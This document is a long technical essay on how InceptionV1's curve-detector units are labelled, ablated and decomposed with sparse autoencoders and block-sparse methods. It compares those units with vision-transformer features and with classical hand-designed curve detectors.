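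The closest claim is in *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in interpretability, which reports that researchers inserted the handwritten curve units into the network and mostly recovered the original performance. It gives no figures, and the claim is hard to interpret without knowing how much performance the network loses when the original units are removed without a replacement. If that loss were only 0.1 percentage points, a substitute that did nothing would also preserve nearly all of the original accuracy.

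### A plan for the ten units

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. The copy of InceptionV1 should include Gorton's normalisation fix. The layers up to 3b don't change, so the researcher can store their output for each photograph and rerun only the later layers.

The controls should come from the same 5×5 branch, which has 66 candidates once its 30 curve-related units are excluded. For each curve unit, the researcher lists the five candidates most similar in how often they fire, how strongly they respond, and total weight size. Weight size is included because Zhou and colleagues found that it predicted damage both overall and to single classes. Drawing one candidate from each list, without repeats, gives a matched set of ten.

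With 199 such sets, the chance of seeing so large an effect if the curve family were no different from the controls is approximately

p = (1 + k) / 200

where k is the number of control sets that do at least as much damage as the curve family. If 9 control sets do, p is 0.05. The sets will overlap because there are only 66 candidates, so drawing thousands more would add little.

The researcher then removes each curve unit alone, all ten together, and all 30 curve-related units. If removing all 30 reduces performance far more than removing the ten and the other 20 separately would suggest, each group was compensating when the other was removed. The researcher also repeats the main comparisons with resampled activations to check whether the result depends on zeroing.

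Predictions about particular classes should be tested on photographs that weren't used to make them. For example, derivatives computed on training photographs can identify the 20 classes whose scores depend most on the curve units. Those classes can then be tested as a group on their 1,000 validation photographs. A single class has only 50, so one changed answer moves its accuracy by 2 percentage points.

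### Reading an invented result

Suppose that removing the ten units makes 260 photographs wrong that were right before, and 210 right that were wrong. The net loss is 50 out of 50,000, or 0.1 percentage points. Both runs use the same photographs, so only the 470 that changed matter for the comparison. The paired test, known as McNemar's test, gives

z = (260 − 210) / √(260 + 210) ≈ 2.3

If losses and gains were equally likely, a difference this large in either direction would occur about 2% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the loss is 0.015 to 0.185 points. Treating the two runs as if they used different photographs would hide the effect, because the standard error at 70% accuracy would be about 0.29 points.

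This would be reasonable evidence that removing the family slightly lowers this network's accuracy. It would be weaker if the researcher had also tested the ten units one at a time and reported the most striking result. With eleven tests, a common correction requires a p-value below about 0.0045, and this one is about 0.02.

The z-value also doesn't show that the family is special. If a third of the matched control sets lost more than 0.1 points, the curve units would be ordinary members of their branch. If only 2 of the 199 did, p would be 0.015, and the family would seem to matter more than similar units. Even then, the cause might not be curves. The network was probably unsure about many of the 470 photographs, so any small change could have altered its answers. The researcher should check whether the curve units were more active on the 260 newly misclassified photographs than on others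 about which the network had been equally unsure.

Results for individual classes are even easier to misread. If the 470 changes fell at random across 1,000 classes, about two classes would have a net loss of three or more photographs, or at least 6 points. Someone looking for the worst-affected class afterwards would find one of these and could easily invent a reason why recognizing it depends on curves.

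A net loss of 0.1 points would also not show that the network makes little use of curves, since other units might have supplied the same information. The test treats the photographs as a sample but includes only one network, so it cannot show how a second InceptionV1, trained from a different random start, would respond.

Suppose the same ablation also reduced the 4a circle units' responses to drawn circles by 80%, while ablating the control sets reduced them by 5%. The curve units would have a clear role in detecting circles, even though the final labels hardly depend on them. The network may have other ways to distinguish a clock from a plate.

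## When curvature is carried by several units together

Labelling one unit at a time works well for 3b:379, but other observations about InceptionV1 fit this approach badly. At some orientations, no unit in 3b peaks. The "double curve" units of 3b respond to arcs in two quite different orientations, so a label that named only one would be wrong. In conv2d2 and 3a, curve units have a second, weaker peak 180 degrees from the first. These observations would make sense if the network represented a curve with several units at once. A label for one unit would then describe only part of the representation.

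### What a gap in the family means

A network can still detect a curve whose orientation falls between those that two units prefer. In the earlier example of two units 72 degrees apart, an arc halfway between them excited both to 14% of their maximum. If the arc turns 10 degrees towards the first unit, the responses become 35% and 4%. A fainter arc would lower both responses in roughly the same proportion, so their ratio still indicates the orientation. Neuroscientists call this a population code, because the information is in the pattern of responses across several cells.

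A double curve unit responds to either of two arcs. Its response alone can't show which arc is present, but the responses of nearby ordinary curve units can.

### More features than units

Sharing units also lets a layer represent more features than it has units, which is called superposition. For example, four units, A to D, can represent six features if each feature is assigned to a different pair of units. When feature AB has strength 1, units A and B each respond at 0.71. A later unit can detect AB by multiplying both responses by 0.71 and adding them, which gives 1. A later unit that detects AC gets 0.5, because A is active but C is not, and one that detects CD gets 0. With a bias of −0.5 and a ReLU, only the AB detector stays active.

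Each of the four units takes part in three features, so each would look polysemantic. The scheme fails when AB and CD occur together, because all four units are then active and every pair seems to be present. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely coincide. Two arcs with very different orientations probably seldom share the same midpoint, so using one unit for both would cause little interference.

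In a population code, several units jointly represent one property that varies continuously, such as orientation. This differs from superposition, in which separate features share the same units. Curve units could be involved in both, and a method designed to undo superposition may mishandle a population code.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the features from a large sample of activations. Let x be the list of responses of a layer's units at one image position. The autoencoder approximates it as

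x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

where b is a constant list, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, with one number per unit, and fᵢ(x) is the feature's activation, which cannot be negative. There are more features than units, but only a few should be active at a time. Training typically minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) · |dᵢ|

where x̂ is the approximation, |dᵢ| is the length of the direction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on activity, known as an L1 penalty. Without the factor |dᵢ|, training could lower the penalty just by making the activations smaller and the directions longer. Gorton included this factor instead of fixing the lengths in advance.

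### New curve features in 3b

Gorton trained a separate autoencoder for each of InceptionV1's five early layers. Training used activations from ten positions in each ImageNet training photograph and ran for about 500 passes, or 5 billion activations. Most positions produce small activations, often because they show background, so Gorton sampled positions with large activations more often. This saved computation and probably also led the autoencoder to devote more features to rare, strong responses, such as those to clear curves. For 3b, the autoencoder was trained only on the 5×5 branch. By default, each autoencoder had eight features for every input unit and a λ of 3.5 × 10⁻⁶.

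Some of the resulting features closely matched the ten known curve units, while others peaked at orientations where no unit does. Gorton plotted the responses of both features and units to drawn arcs of many radii and orientations, using radial tuning curves on the same scale, so their peaks can be compared directly. The published plots show only a subset of the new features, and Gorton gives no count, so it is unclear whether the features fill every gap between the units' preferred orientations. Gorton presents the work as an early set of examples, not a systematic survey.

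The autoencoder also separated meanings that a single unit combines. Feature 1014 of 3b is a general boundary detector. The unit that contributes most to it, 3b:376, responds most strongly to boundaries with fur on one side. The autoencoder appears to split that unit's response between the general detector and a fur-specific detector with the same orientation. A researcher who labelled 3b:376 "fur boundary" would have described its strongest responses correctly but missed the more general feature.

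### Splitting a double curve unit

The most striking example is a double curve unit, which Gorton labels 3b:359 in the main text but 3b:349 in a figure caption. Both numbers belong to the 5×5 branch, so the layer's structure doesn't show which is right. Anyone repeating the analysis can tell by presenting drawn arcs to both units and choosing the one whose response has two peaks.

Three features account for most of this unit's response. Two each respond to one of the arcs, and the third still responds to the double curve. Gorton suspected the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more with a larger λ. As λ increased, the maximum activation of the double curve feature fell, while that of each single-curve feature rose.

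This result is expected if the unit combines two separate features, but the penalty alone could also produce it. For example, a double curve unit and two ordinary curve units, one for each arc, might respond to the left arc with (1, 1, 0) and to the right arc with (1, 0, 1). An autoencoder could use one feature per unit. Each arc would then activate two features at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. The autoencoder could instead use one feature along (1, 1, 0) and another along (1, 0, 1). Each arc would then activate only one feature, at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both options reproduce the responses exactly, but the second has a lower penalty, and the difference grows with λ.

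The autoencoder would therefore tend to drop the double curve feature even if later layers used the unit to signal "either arc". Gorton's result shows that single-curve features can describe most of the unit's activity, but not how the network uses that activity.

The weights into 4a could help settle this. If a 4a unit has positive weights from the double curve unit and from ordinary curve units for both arcs, it probably uses the double curve unit to detect either arc. If it has a positive weight from the double curve unit and a negative weight from an ordinary curve unit for one arc, it is probably isolating the other arc. Different 4a units could use the double curve unit differently, in which case no single description of it would be complete.

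### Features that cross branches

An autoencoder trained on one branch can't find a feature that is spread over several. Gorton expected features to stay mostly in the branch whose filter size suits them best. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025), Bozoukov considered sharing between branches significant and trained autoencoders on whole layers, from 4a to 4e, instead of single branches.

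A k-sparse autoencoder replaces the L1 penalty with a direct limit, set by the researcher, on how many features can be active. It keeps the k largest feature activations at each position and sets the others to zero. Bozoukov used k = 32, with 16 features for every unit, and trained each autoencoder on about a billion activations. Ordinary autoencoders can have many dead features, which almost never activate. In one trained on a language model, 22 million of the 34 million features were dead. Bozoukov reduced this problem by using the same weights, transposed, to compute the features and to rebuild the activations.

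The 5×5 branch of 4a seemed to specialise in complex geometric shapes, and the 5×5 branches of later layers in animals, including their poses and body parts. To measure this, Bozoukov calculated how much of each feature's direction lies in the branch. One animal feature in 4c had about 40% of its total length there, but this is hard to interpret because Bozoukov doesn't specify whether the measure uses lengths or squared lengths. The branch has 64 of the layer's 512 units, so a feature spread evenly over the layer would have 12.5% of its squared length there, or 35% of its length. If the measure uses lengths, 40% would indicate very little specialisation.

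The study doesn't cover 3b and reports no curve features. It does suggest an obvious extension of Gorton's work, training an autoencoder on all 480 units of 3b. If a curve feature depended substantially on units outside the 5×5 branch, Gorton's autoencoder would have recovered only part of it.

### A continuous loop instead of separate features

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structuring Sparsity* that the ten units and the SAE features are fragments of a single structure, so finding more features may be the wrong way to fill the gaps. As an arc turns through 360 degrees, the activation list x changes smoothly and returns to its starting values, tracing a closed loop that the researchers call a curve manifold. A manifold is a smooth shape, such as a circle or a sphere, that can lie inside a space with many more dimensions.

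The simplest case shows why an SAE breaks such a loop into pieces. Suppose orientation θ produces the point (cos θ, sin θ) on the unit circle, and the SAE can use only one feature at a time. Its features are evenly spaced directions around the circle, and it approximates each point with the nearest one. With n features, the worst squared error is sin²(180°/n).

| Features | Spacing | Worst squared error |
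|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 50% |
| 10 | 36° | 9.5% |
| 20 | 18° | 2.4% |
| 40 | 9° | 0.6% |

Each added feature reduces the error, although the circle has no separate parts for the features to detect. The number of curve features therefore depends on how many the researcher allows and how strong the penalty is for using two at once. Four features with directions at right angles would reproduce every point exactly with two active at a time, but with more total activity.

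This makes Gorton's new curve features less surprising. The loop passes through the gaps between the ten units, so we would expect an autoencoder with enough features to put some there, whether or not the network treats those orientations as separate features. Fel and colleagues argue more generally that the tiling of orientations is the expected result of applying ordinary sparsity to a curved structure.

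### Block sparsity

The alternative that Fel and colleagues propose is to group directions into blocks. Their approximation is

x ≈ Σ z_g · D_g

where D_g is a set of b directions that form block g, and z_g is a list of b coordinates that specify a point within the block. Ideally, training would minimise

½ |x − x̂|² + λ · (number of blocks in use)

Using a block adds a fixed penalty, which is the same for every point inside it. A block with two directions could represent the whole circle in the example above without error. The length of z_g would indicate how strongly a curve is present, and the proportions of its coordinates would indicate the curve's orientation. The coordinates can be negative, unlike SAE activations, because a loop around zero has to pass through negative values.

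Finding the exact minimum is generally impractical, so the researchers designed three approximations, which they call block-sparse featurizers. The version they used for curves has directions at right angles to one another within each block. It projects x onto every block and keeps only the k blocks with the longest projections.

They first tested all three on artificial data with 128 known factors, four of them active in each example. Half the factors were line segments and half were curved shapes such as circles and spheres. On average, a single block recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of its matching factor, compared with about 53% for an ordinary SAE. Because the researchers created the data by adding up low-dimensional shapes, as the method expects, this confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not that they hold in InceptionV1.

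### The curve block in InceptionV1

Fel and colleagues gave each block 16 dimensions for InceptionV1 and showed the network drawn arcs at orientations around the full circle. One block was active at every orientation, and its output traced a single connected loop. They place the curve units in the network's early layers but do not name the layer used in this experiment.

The researchers then divided the block's output into harmonics. The first harmonic completes one cycle while the arc turns once, the second completes two, and so on. The first three accounted for 89% of the variance. As a control, they replaced everything in the input except the first harmonic with random noise of the same energy, then passed the result through the same block. The last column in the table comes from a separate calculation, explained below.

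| Harmonic | Curve block | Network's raw response | Control with noise | Units with one Gaussian peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 58.9% | 43.6% | 65.6% | 43% |
| second | 18.3% | 25.9% | 0.04% | 30% |
| third | 12.0% | 16.8% | 0.04% | 16% |
| fourth | 7.2% | 7.4% | 0.04% | 7% |

In the control, almost nothing appeared in any single higher harmonic, so the second and third harmonics must come from the network's response to curves, not from noise or the way the block works.

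But ordinary tuned units also produce higher harmonics, because the first harmonic alone rises and falls too gradually to form a narrow peak. If a unit has a single Gaussian peak with a standard deviation of s radians, the strength of harmonic n in its tuning curve is proportional to exp(−n²s²). The position of the peak doesn't matter, so a family of units with equally wide peaks has the same proportions of harmonics as any one of its members. The last column shows these proportions for a standard deviation of 20 degrees (0.35 radians), and they are close to those of the network's raw response.

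As the arc turns, the responses of ten units with single peaks trace a loop that has harmonics beyond the first, so the harmonics don't show that the network has a different kind of curve code from the one already described. "Ten tuned units" and "one manifold" can both accurately describe the same responses. The harmonics' proportions also depend partly on the featurizer, since the block gives the first harmonic a larger share than the raw response does.

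Training put the whole loop in one block, which is the more informative result. The featurizer was not given labels showing which images had similar curves, and it could have divided the orientations among several blocks. The block's size weakens this evidence somewhat. The responses of ten units can vary in at most ten dimensions, so a 16-dimensional block could hold all of that variation. The evidence would be stronger if blocks of two to six dimensions also kept the loop together.

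The curve block has not been tested for generality or purity. The analysis varied only the orientation of drawn arcs, so it doesn't show how the block represents radius or what else activates it. A large block can carry more unrelated content than a single unit, so it needs the same checks as 3b:379, including a look at photographs that activate it weakly.

### Why some units have two peaks

Fel and colleagues use the harmonics to explain the second peaks of some curve units, which they attribute to the second harmonic. The loop's nth harmonic provides two quantities, cos nθ and sin nθ. Suppose a unit gives them the weights cos nφ and sin nφ. Its weighted sum is

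cos nφ · cos nθ + sin nφ · sin nθ = cos n(θ − φ)

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 whenever n(θ − φ) is a multiple of 360 degrees. For n = 1, this happens once per turn, at θ = φ. For n = 2, it happens at φ and at φ + 180 degrees, because turning the arc by 180 degrees turns the doubled angle by 360. Doubling the orientations of an arch and a U (90 and 270 degrees) gives 180 and 540 degrees, which are the same angle, so the second harmonic cannot distinguish an arch from a U.

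A unit that used only the second harmonic would have two equal peaks. The curve units in 3a respond only weakly to opposing arcs, so they would have to combine both harmonics. For example,

cos(θ − φ) + 1.5 · cos 2(θ − φ)

equals 2.5 at the preferred orientation and 0.5 at the opposite one, and it is negative in between. After a ReLU, the unit would have one strong peak and one weak one, as in 3a. If the second weight were below 1, the value at the opposite orientation would be negative and the ReLU would remove the second peak entirely. Higher harmonics can therefore contribute to a unit with only one visible peak, including the ten units of 3b.

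Fel and colleagues report no test on the units with two peaks. A more familiar explanation is that an arch and a U have the same tangent at their midpoints, so a unit that adds up short horizontal lines will respond to both. The two explanations are compatible, because the second harmonic of a curve's orientation is equivalent to the orientation of that shared tangent.

The claim that a unit "reads" from the manifold is also unclear. In one sense it is true by definition, because each unit's response is one of the numbers in x and the loop describes how those numbers change together. A causal claim would have to be about the layer below. A researcher could test it by removing the second-harmonic part of conv2d2's response to an arc and checking whether the second peak in 3a disappears while the first remains.

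### Curve features in a vision transformer

A vision transformer has no convolutional channels, which would be natural candidates for labels. It cuts the image into square patches and represents each with a list of numbers. Every layer adds to these lists, partly through attention, which passes information between patches. The accumulated list is called the residual stream. Since the network does not apply a ReLU separately to each number in the stream, there is less reason to expect any one number to have a clear meaning.

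*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* trained k-sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the residual streams of three transformers. These were a model trained on labelled photographs, CLIP (trained on pairs of images and captions) and DINOv2 (trained without labels). The researchers annotated 200 features in each layer, about 6,600 in all. They and 16 people from outside the field also rated how interpretable features and individual neurons were, without knowing which was which. Both groups rated the features higher in every layer. This favours labelling SAE features rather than neurons in transformers, although ratings based on the images that activate a unit most can't show whether a label is correct.

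The second layer of the transformer trained with labels contained features that each responded to curves at a particular angle. Together, their tuning curves covered the full circle. The test images had a drawn curve in every patch, with various angles and curvatures. For each feature, the researchers took the largest activation over all patches in an image, then the largest over all images with the same angle.

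Taking the maximum twice can make coverage look better than it is. Curve detectors tolerate more rotation in tight arcs than in gentle ones. If the maximum at some angle comes from a tight arc, the plotted peak will be broader than the peak for gentle curves, which could hide a gap in coverage of gentle curves. Plotting separate tuning curves for each curvature would avoid this.

A convolutional filter slides across the image, but a transformer's patches have fixed borders. A transformer feature's response can therefore depend on where a shape falls on the patch grid. One first-layer feature responded to an L-shaped corner only when the corner was well aligned with the grid, and not when it was split between patches. The study did not test for this effect with curves, because each patch in its curve images had its own curve.

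Patch size also limits how much a single patch can show about curvature. In a transformer with patches 16 pixels wide, an arc with a radius of 60 pixels bulges by only about half a pixel across one patch, while an arc with a radius of 10 pixels bulges by 4. A feature that depends on one patch could easily detect the tighter arc but would have trouble distinguishing the gentler one from a straight line. By the second layer, attention may already have combined information from neighbouring patches, so these features may depend on more than one patch. Shifting one drawn arc across the image in steps of 2 or 4 pixels would show how much the patch grid affects them.

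The researchers also traced what contributes to an upper-half curve feature two layers after the earliest line features. Colour-contrast features contribute to a line feature, which contributes to a simpler curve feature, and lines and curves together contribute to the final one. They found similar sequences in CLIP and DINOv2, where lines at different angles combine into curves. These sequences resemble the progression from contrast to lines to curves in InceptionV1. But the transformer connections are estimated from derivatives and averaged over patches, so unlike the weight maps of 3b, they do not show whether the pieces lie along an arc.

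### Choosing what to label

The same arc looks different depending on whether the researcher labels units, SAE features or blocks. Each choice also involves an assumption that can affect the findings.

| What gets the label | Assumption | How an arc in a gap appears | What the assumption can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| single unit | each unit has its own meaning | weak responses in neighbouring units | gaps and apparent double meanings |
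| SAE feature | only a few directions are active at once | strong activation of a separate feature | many features for one continuous property |
| block | only a few low-dimensional groups are active at once | a point on the curve loop | unrelated features joined in one block |

The network computes with single units, applying the ReLU to each one separately and connecting them through learned weights. Two researchers with the same copy of InceptionV1 will also find the same unit 3b:379, whereas their autoencoders may give different features. The unit is therefore a sensible starting point for studying weights or ablating part of the network, even if its label is incomplete.

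SAE features are better suited to separating a unit's distinct meanings, as with the boundary unit that also responds to fur, than to counting curve detectors. Training several autoencoders from different random starts can help show whether the new curve features are distinct parts of the network. If the features peak at the same orientations every time, something in the network probably favours those orientations. If the peaks move around the circle between runs, the autoencoder is probably dividing a continuous loop at arbitrary points.

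Blocks fit a continuous property better, but the general evidence for them comes mostly from DINOv3, a transformer newer than InceptionV1 and trained without labels. Fel and colleagues compared methods by how many bits each needs to describe an activation. Recording which 4 of 400 separate directions are active takes about 30 bits, while recording which one of 100 four-direction blocks is active takes fewer than 7. The total also includes the bits needed for the coordinates and the remaining error. On DINOv3, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions, and the version used for curves did best with two to four dimensions per block. The researchers didn't report this comparison for InceptionV1. A shorter description also may not match how later layers use the activations, and Fel and colleagues present their model as a hypothesis.

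An intervention could provide that missing evidence. Fel and colleagues changed the coordinates of blocks in SDXL, an image generator, and the generated images changed in related ways, but they did not try this on the curve block. In InceptionV1, a researcher could show the network an arch, replace the block's coordinates with those for the same arch turned by 36 degrees, and leave everything else unchanged. If the block carries the orientation that later layers use, the circle units in 4a should respond much as they do to an image of the turned arch.

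## How learned curve units differ from hand-designed detectors

Engineers detected curves with formulas and hand-built filters long before anyone trained InceptionV1. Some hand-designed detectors give a curve's radius, and one can prove that the answer is right for an ideal image, though photographs are far from ideal. Learned units have no such guarantee. A response of 300 from unit 3b:379 means that a patch contains something like the unit's preferred arc, but it doesn't give the arc's radius.

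### Curvature from a formula

An isophote is a line of equal brightness, like a contour line on a map. Along the edge of an object, the isophote's curvature is the curvature of the edge. One can compute it from the brightness I without tracing the edge:

κ = (Ixx·Iy² − 2·Ix·Iy·Ixy + Iyy·Ix²) / (Ix² + Iy²)^(3/2)

Ix and Iy are the rates at which brightness changes along the two axes, and Ixx, Iyy and Ixy are the rates at which those rates change.

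The image I = x² + y² is a dark spot that brightens with distance, so its isophotes are circles. Here Ix = 2x, Iy = 2y, Ixx = Iyy = 2 and Ixy = 0. At distance r from the centre, the numerator is 8y² + 8x² = 8r² and the denominator is (4r²)^(3/2) = 8r³, so the curvature is κ = 1/r. At a radius of 60 pixels, the curvature is about 0.017 per pixel.

Doubling the contrast multiplies the numerator and denominator of the curvature κ by eight, so κ stays the same. Swapping light and dark reverses the sign of κ, but it also reverses the gradient, the direction in which brightness increases fastest. The gradient multiplied by the sign of κ therefore always points in the direction the arc bulges. In an ideal image, five derivatives give a curve's curvature and orientation exactly.

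Pixels make curvature much harder to estimate from derivatives. If brightness rises by 30 grey levels per pixel across a horizontal edge, Ix is zero and the size of κ is Ixx/Iy, so a radius of 60 pixels corresponds to an Ixx of only 0.5 grey levels. Most photographs store brightness in whole grey levels, and rounding alone can change the usual estimate of Ixx, I(x+1) − 2·I(x) + I(x−1), by up to 2. Blurring the image first reduces this error but also merges neighbouring contours. A curve unit in 3b can instead use a region up to 91 pixels wide, and across 60 pixels the same arc bulges by more than 7 pixels.

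In flat regions, the curvature formula divides by a number close to zero, so slight noise can produce a very large value. Nouri (2025), in *An MLP Baseline for Handwriting Recognition Using Planar Curvature and Gradient Orientation*, also warns that curvature can spike where strokes end or meet. The largest values therefore tend to mark corners, line ends and noise. To find arcs with a radius of about 60 pixels, a detector has to keep values near 0.017 and ignore places where the gradient is weak.

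### Oriented filters

A Gabor filter is a striped pattern that fades out towards its edges:

g = exp(−(u² + γ²v²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πu/λ + ψ)

where u is the distance across the stripes, v the distance along them, λ the width of one full stripe cycle, σ the size of the patch, γ its elongation and ψ the position of the stripes. The filter detects lines or edges at one orientation. Since the first layers of trained networks contain similar filters, some engineers build them in. *Gabor Filter Assisted Energy Efficient Fast Learning Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) uses fixed Gabor filters in place of learned ones.

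One Gabor filter can't detect a curve, but a bank of them can estimate a contour's direction at each point, and curvature is how fast that direction changes. Two points 20 pixels apart along an arc of radius 60 pixels differ in direction by 19 degrees, or 0.33 radians, which gives a curvature of 0.33/20, or about 0.017 radians per pixel. A bank with eight orientations has steps of 22.5 degrees, so the same filter will often respond most at both points and the arc will look straight. *Deformable kernels for early vision* describes the general problem that sampling orientations in steps makes a detector treat some directions differently from others.

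Steerable filters solve this problem. Freeman and Adelson (1991), in *The design and use of steerable filters*, built filters at any orientation by combining a few fixed ones. In the simplest case, a filter G that measures the change in brightness along one direction satisfies

G(θ) = cos θ · G(0°) + sin θ · G(90°)

The responses combine in the same way. If the two fixed filters give responses of 3 and 4, the response at angle θ is 3 cos θ + 4 sin θ. This peaks at 5 when θ is about 53 degrees, and it can be computed without applying a filter at that angle.

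Narrower tuning requires more filters, two for each harmonic of the tuning curve. Ten linear filters can represent five harmonics, which account for about 99% of the variation in a Gaussian peak with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, so they could cover the circle almost evenly. The ten units in 3b leave gaps because they are unevenly spaced and their ReLUs remove the negative responses that steering would require.

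The responses of steerable filters can still be ambiguous, because most oriented filters look either the same or exactly reversed in sign after a half turn. Simoncelli and Farid (1996), in *Steerable Wedge Filters for Local Orientation Analysis*, showed that such filters produce two peaks at the end of a line, one towards the line and one in the opposite direction, where there is nothing. At a right-angled corner, the peaks matched neither arm.

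They designed asymmetric, wedge-shaped filters to correct this. A set of ten filters gave a single peak at a line's end but blurred the two arms of a corner together, while a set of 18 separated them. The set of 18 would make a good baseline for testing line-ending units, because it gives one peak where a line stops and two where it continues. The subtraction model of Dobbins and colleagues, by contrast, can't distinguish a short line from an arc.

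### Voting for circles

The Hough transform looks for whole circles. A circle with centre (a, b) and radius r satisfies

(x − a)² + (y − b)² = r²

The program sets up a grid with one cell for each combination of centre coordinates a and b and radius r. In Queen's University's *Hough Circle Detection*, each edge pixel then adds a vote to the cell for every circle it could lie on, and cells with many votes indicate likely circles. A complete circle of radius 60 has about 377 edge pixels, and each adds a vote to the correct cell. A 100-degree arc of that circle has about 105, so the method can recover the centre and radius even when most of the rim is hidden.

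In *Use of the Hough transformation to detect lines and curves in pictures*, Duda and Hart (1972) extended Hough's method for straight lines to other curves. They cautioned that the curve should have few parameters, because the method uses a grid with a cell for every combination of parameter values. With 200 × 200 possible centres and 50 radii, the grid for circles has 2 million cells. Ellipses have two more parameters, and 50 steps for each would raise the number to 5 billion. A grid that large would make it hard in practice to find the tilted rims of cups and pans that excite unit 4a:406.

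Real contours are rarely perfect circles, and *Finding circles by an array of accumulators* extends the approach to approximate circles and arcs. The accumulator cells must be large enough to collect the votes of a slightly irregular rim but small enough to separate votes from unrelated edges. Texture is also a problem because every hair in a patch of fur can add votes, and the standard method has no equivalent of a curve unit's inhibitory weights to lower a circle's score.

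### Building a filter from an example

COSFIRE (Combination of Shifted Filter Responses) resembles a curve unit more closely, because its output varies with how closely the input matches a shape. Azzopardi and Petkov (2013), in *Trainable COSFIRE Filters for Keypoint Detection and Pattern Recognition*, based the design on the shape-selective V4 cells that Pasupathy and Connor had studied. The program configures a filter from a single example. It applies a bank of Gabor filters and finds peaks in their responses along circles around the example's centre. For each peak, it records the contour's width and orientation and its distance and direction from the centre. An arch might give three entries, one for the horizontal piece at the top and one for the sloping piece on each side.

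To search another image, the program computes the responses for these pieces, blurs them to allow small displacements, and shifts them all to the centre. The output is their weighted geometric mean:

R = (s₁^ω₁ · s₂^ω₂ · … · sₙ^ωₙ)^(1/(ω₁ + … + ωₙ))

where s is the blurred and shifted response for each piece and ω is its weight.

Multiplication makes every piece necessary. With equal weights, three pieces at 0.8 give an output of 0.8, but if one is missing, the output is 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.53. Azzopardi and Petkov found that multiplication worked better than several forms of addition, and they cite evidence from Gheorghiu and Kingdom that human vision also multiplies the parts of a curve.

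A network unit adds its inputs, but a negative bias can still make it require every piece of a shape. With a bias of −1.7, three pieces at 0.8 each produce an output of 0.7, and two produce nothing. Halving the contrast, however, reduces the sum of all three inputs to 1.2, so the unit no longer responds even to the complete shape. The COSFIRE output would only fall by half. The curve units in 3b evidently don't require every piece, because drawn angles excite them when just one side lines up with the preferred arc.

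Rotating a COSFIRE filter means adding the same angle to each piece's orientation and direction. Enlarging it means multiplying each width and distance by the same factor. The response of a filter for a right angle fell to about half its maximum when the drawing turned by 11 degrees and to almost nothing beyond 22.5 degrees, so 16 rotated copies were enough to cover the circle. The copies are exactly evenly spaced, unlike the units of 3b.

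A COSFIRE filter isn't wholly hand-designed, because an example determines which pieces it combines. *Delineation of line patterns in images using B-COSFIRE filters* (2017) describes this configuration as a kind of representation learning. It uses one example, compared with the 1.2 million photographs that trained InceptionV1, but one example doesn't show which changes in colour or texture the filter should ignore.

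In *Classification of Radio Galaxies with trainable COSFIRE filters*, Ndung'u, Grobler and colleagues (2023) compared these filters with deep networks. With 1,180 training images, the filters classified an average of 93.36% of 404 test images correctly. They report that this was the best result on the dataset, and that the filters needed about 20 times fewer operations than a competing network at equal accuracy. Configured filters can therefore do well when data are scarce, but this result is not evidence about curves, because the filters matched arrangements of bright and dark blobs.

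### What has a direct comparison, and what doesn't

The researchers who hand-labelled the photographs for 3b:379 wrote that classical computer vision had arguably not solved curve detection in varied natural images. Nobody seems to have tested their curve units and the designed detectors on the same images, so the table below combines separate measurements with inferences from the formulas.

| Property | Curve units of 3b | Designed detectors | Basis for the comparison |
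|---|---|---|---|
| output | graded match to an arc in one orientation | curvature (isophotes), centre and radius (Hough), graded match (COSFIRE) | definitions |
| radius | each unit accepts a wide range | any radius in an ideal image (isophotes), radii on the grid (Hough), scaled copies (COSFIRE) | measured for the units, otherwise inferred |
| colour and texture | little effect in drawings | greyscale versions miss an edge between equally bright colours, and texture adds false edges | measured for the units, otherwise inferred |
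| corners | weaker response than to an arc | curvature spikes (isophotes), strong only if the example was a similar corner (COSFIRE) | separate tests, partly inferred |
| noise | barely visible changes can shift responses by several standard deviations | large errors at weak edges (isophotes), little effect from marks around the pattern (COSFIRE) | no shared test |
| orientations | uneven, with gaps | continuous (steerable filters), 16 even steps (COSFIRE) | measured for the units, proved or measured for the filters |
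| guarantee | none | exact curvature or steering under ideal conditions | proof |

The COSFIRE entry for noise is based on Azzopardi and Petkov's reasoning that the filter uses only the positions where a piece of contour should appear. But this also means that extra contours don't lower its response, so a dense tangle of lines could contain every piece of an arc by chance. For traffic signs in cluttered scenes, Azzopardi and Petkov added a step that suppresses Gabor responses to texture.

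The 800 hand-labelled crops for 3b:379 would favour that unit in a comparison with hand-designed detectors. The researchers sampled them by the unit's activation, so they would under-represent photographs that excite a COSFIRE filter but not 3b:379. A fairer test would set every detector to fire at the same share of positions, say 11%, and sample crops from each detector's firings. A labeller who didn't know which detector a crop came from could then judge whether it contained a curve.

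### Combing

Learned curve units also show combing, a weak preference for short lines perpendicular to the curve, on either its inner or outer side. This preference is visible in the units' optimised images. An engineer would be unlikely to include it on purpose.

The response to lines sticking out from the preferred shape appears in curve detectors from many networks, including some trained on the scene photographs of Places365. It also appears in line units and in most shape units built from lines. There may be a parallel in the brain. When a team used a procedure similar to feature visualisation on a neuron in macaque V4, the images that excited it most included a round shape with lines sticking out. This is weak evidence because it concerns a single neuron.

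The researchers who described combing offered several explanations without preferring any. One is that man-made curves often come with spokes or, as on clocks, minute marks. Combing might also help later units use curve detectors to find fur, but it also appears in networks trained on scenes, where animals matter less, which is some evidence against this explanation.

Another possible explanation is that the units respond best when a curve's orientation contrasts sharply with its surroundings, since curves that bulge the wrong way inhibit them most. Perpendicular lines provide more of this contrast than a plain background.

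Combing could instead be a side effect of the way the circuit is built. A line or curve unit has to distinguish a single contour from a texture of parallel stripes, and one way to do this is to give units for parallel lines beside the contour weak negative weights. In conv2d1, perpendicular lines inhibit the edge units. Suppose an edge unit beside the contour outputs

e = max(0, parallel − perpendicular)

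and enters the curve unit with a weight of −1. If the parallel input is 5 and the perpendicular input is 0, the curve unit loses 5. A perpendicular input of 3 reduces the loss to 2, and an input of 5 removes it. Larger inputs make no further difference, because e can't fall below zero. The perpendicular lines raise the curve unit's response without any positive weight from units that detect them.

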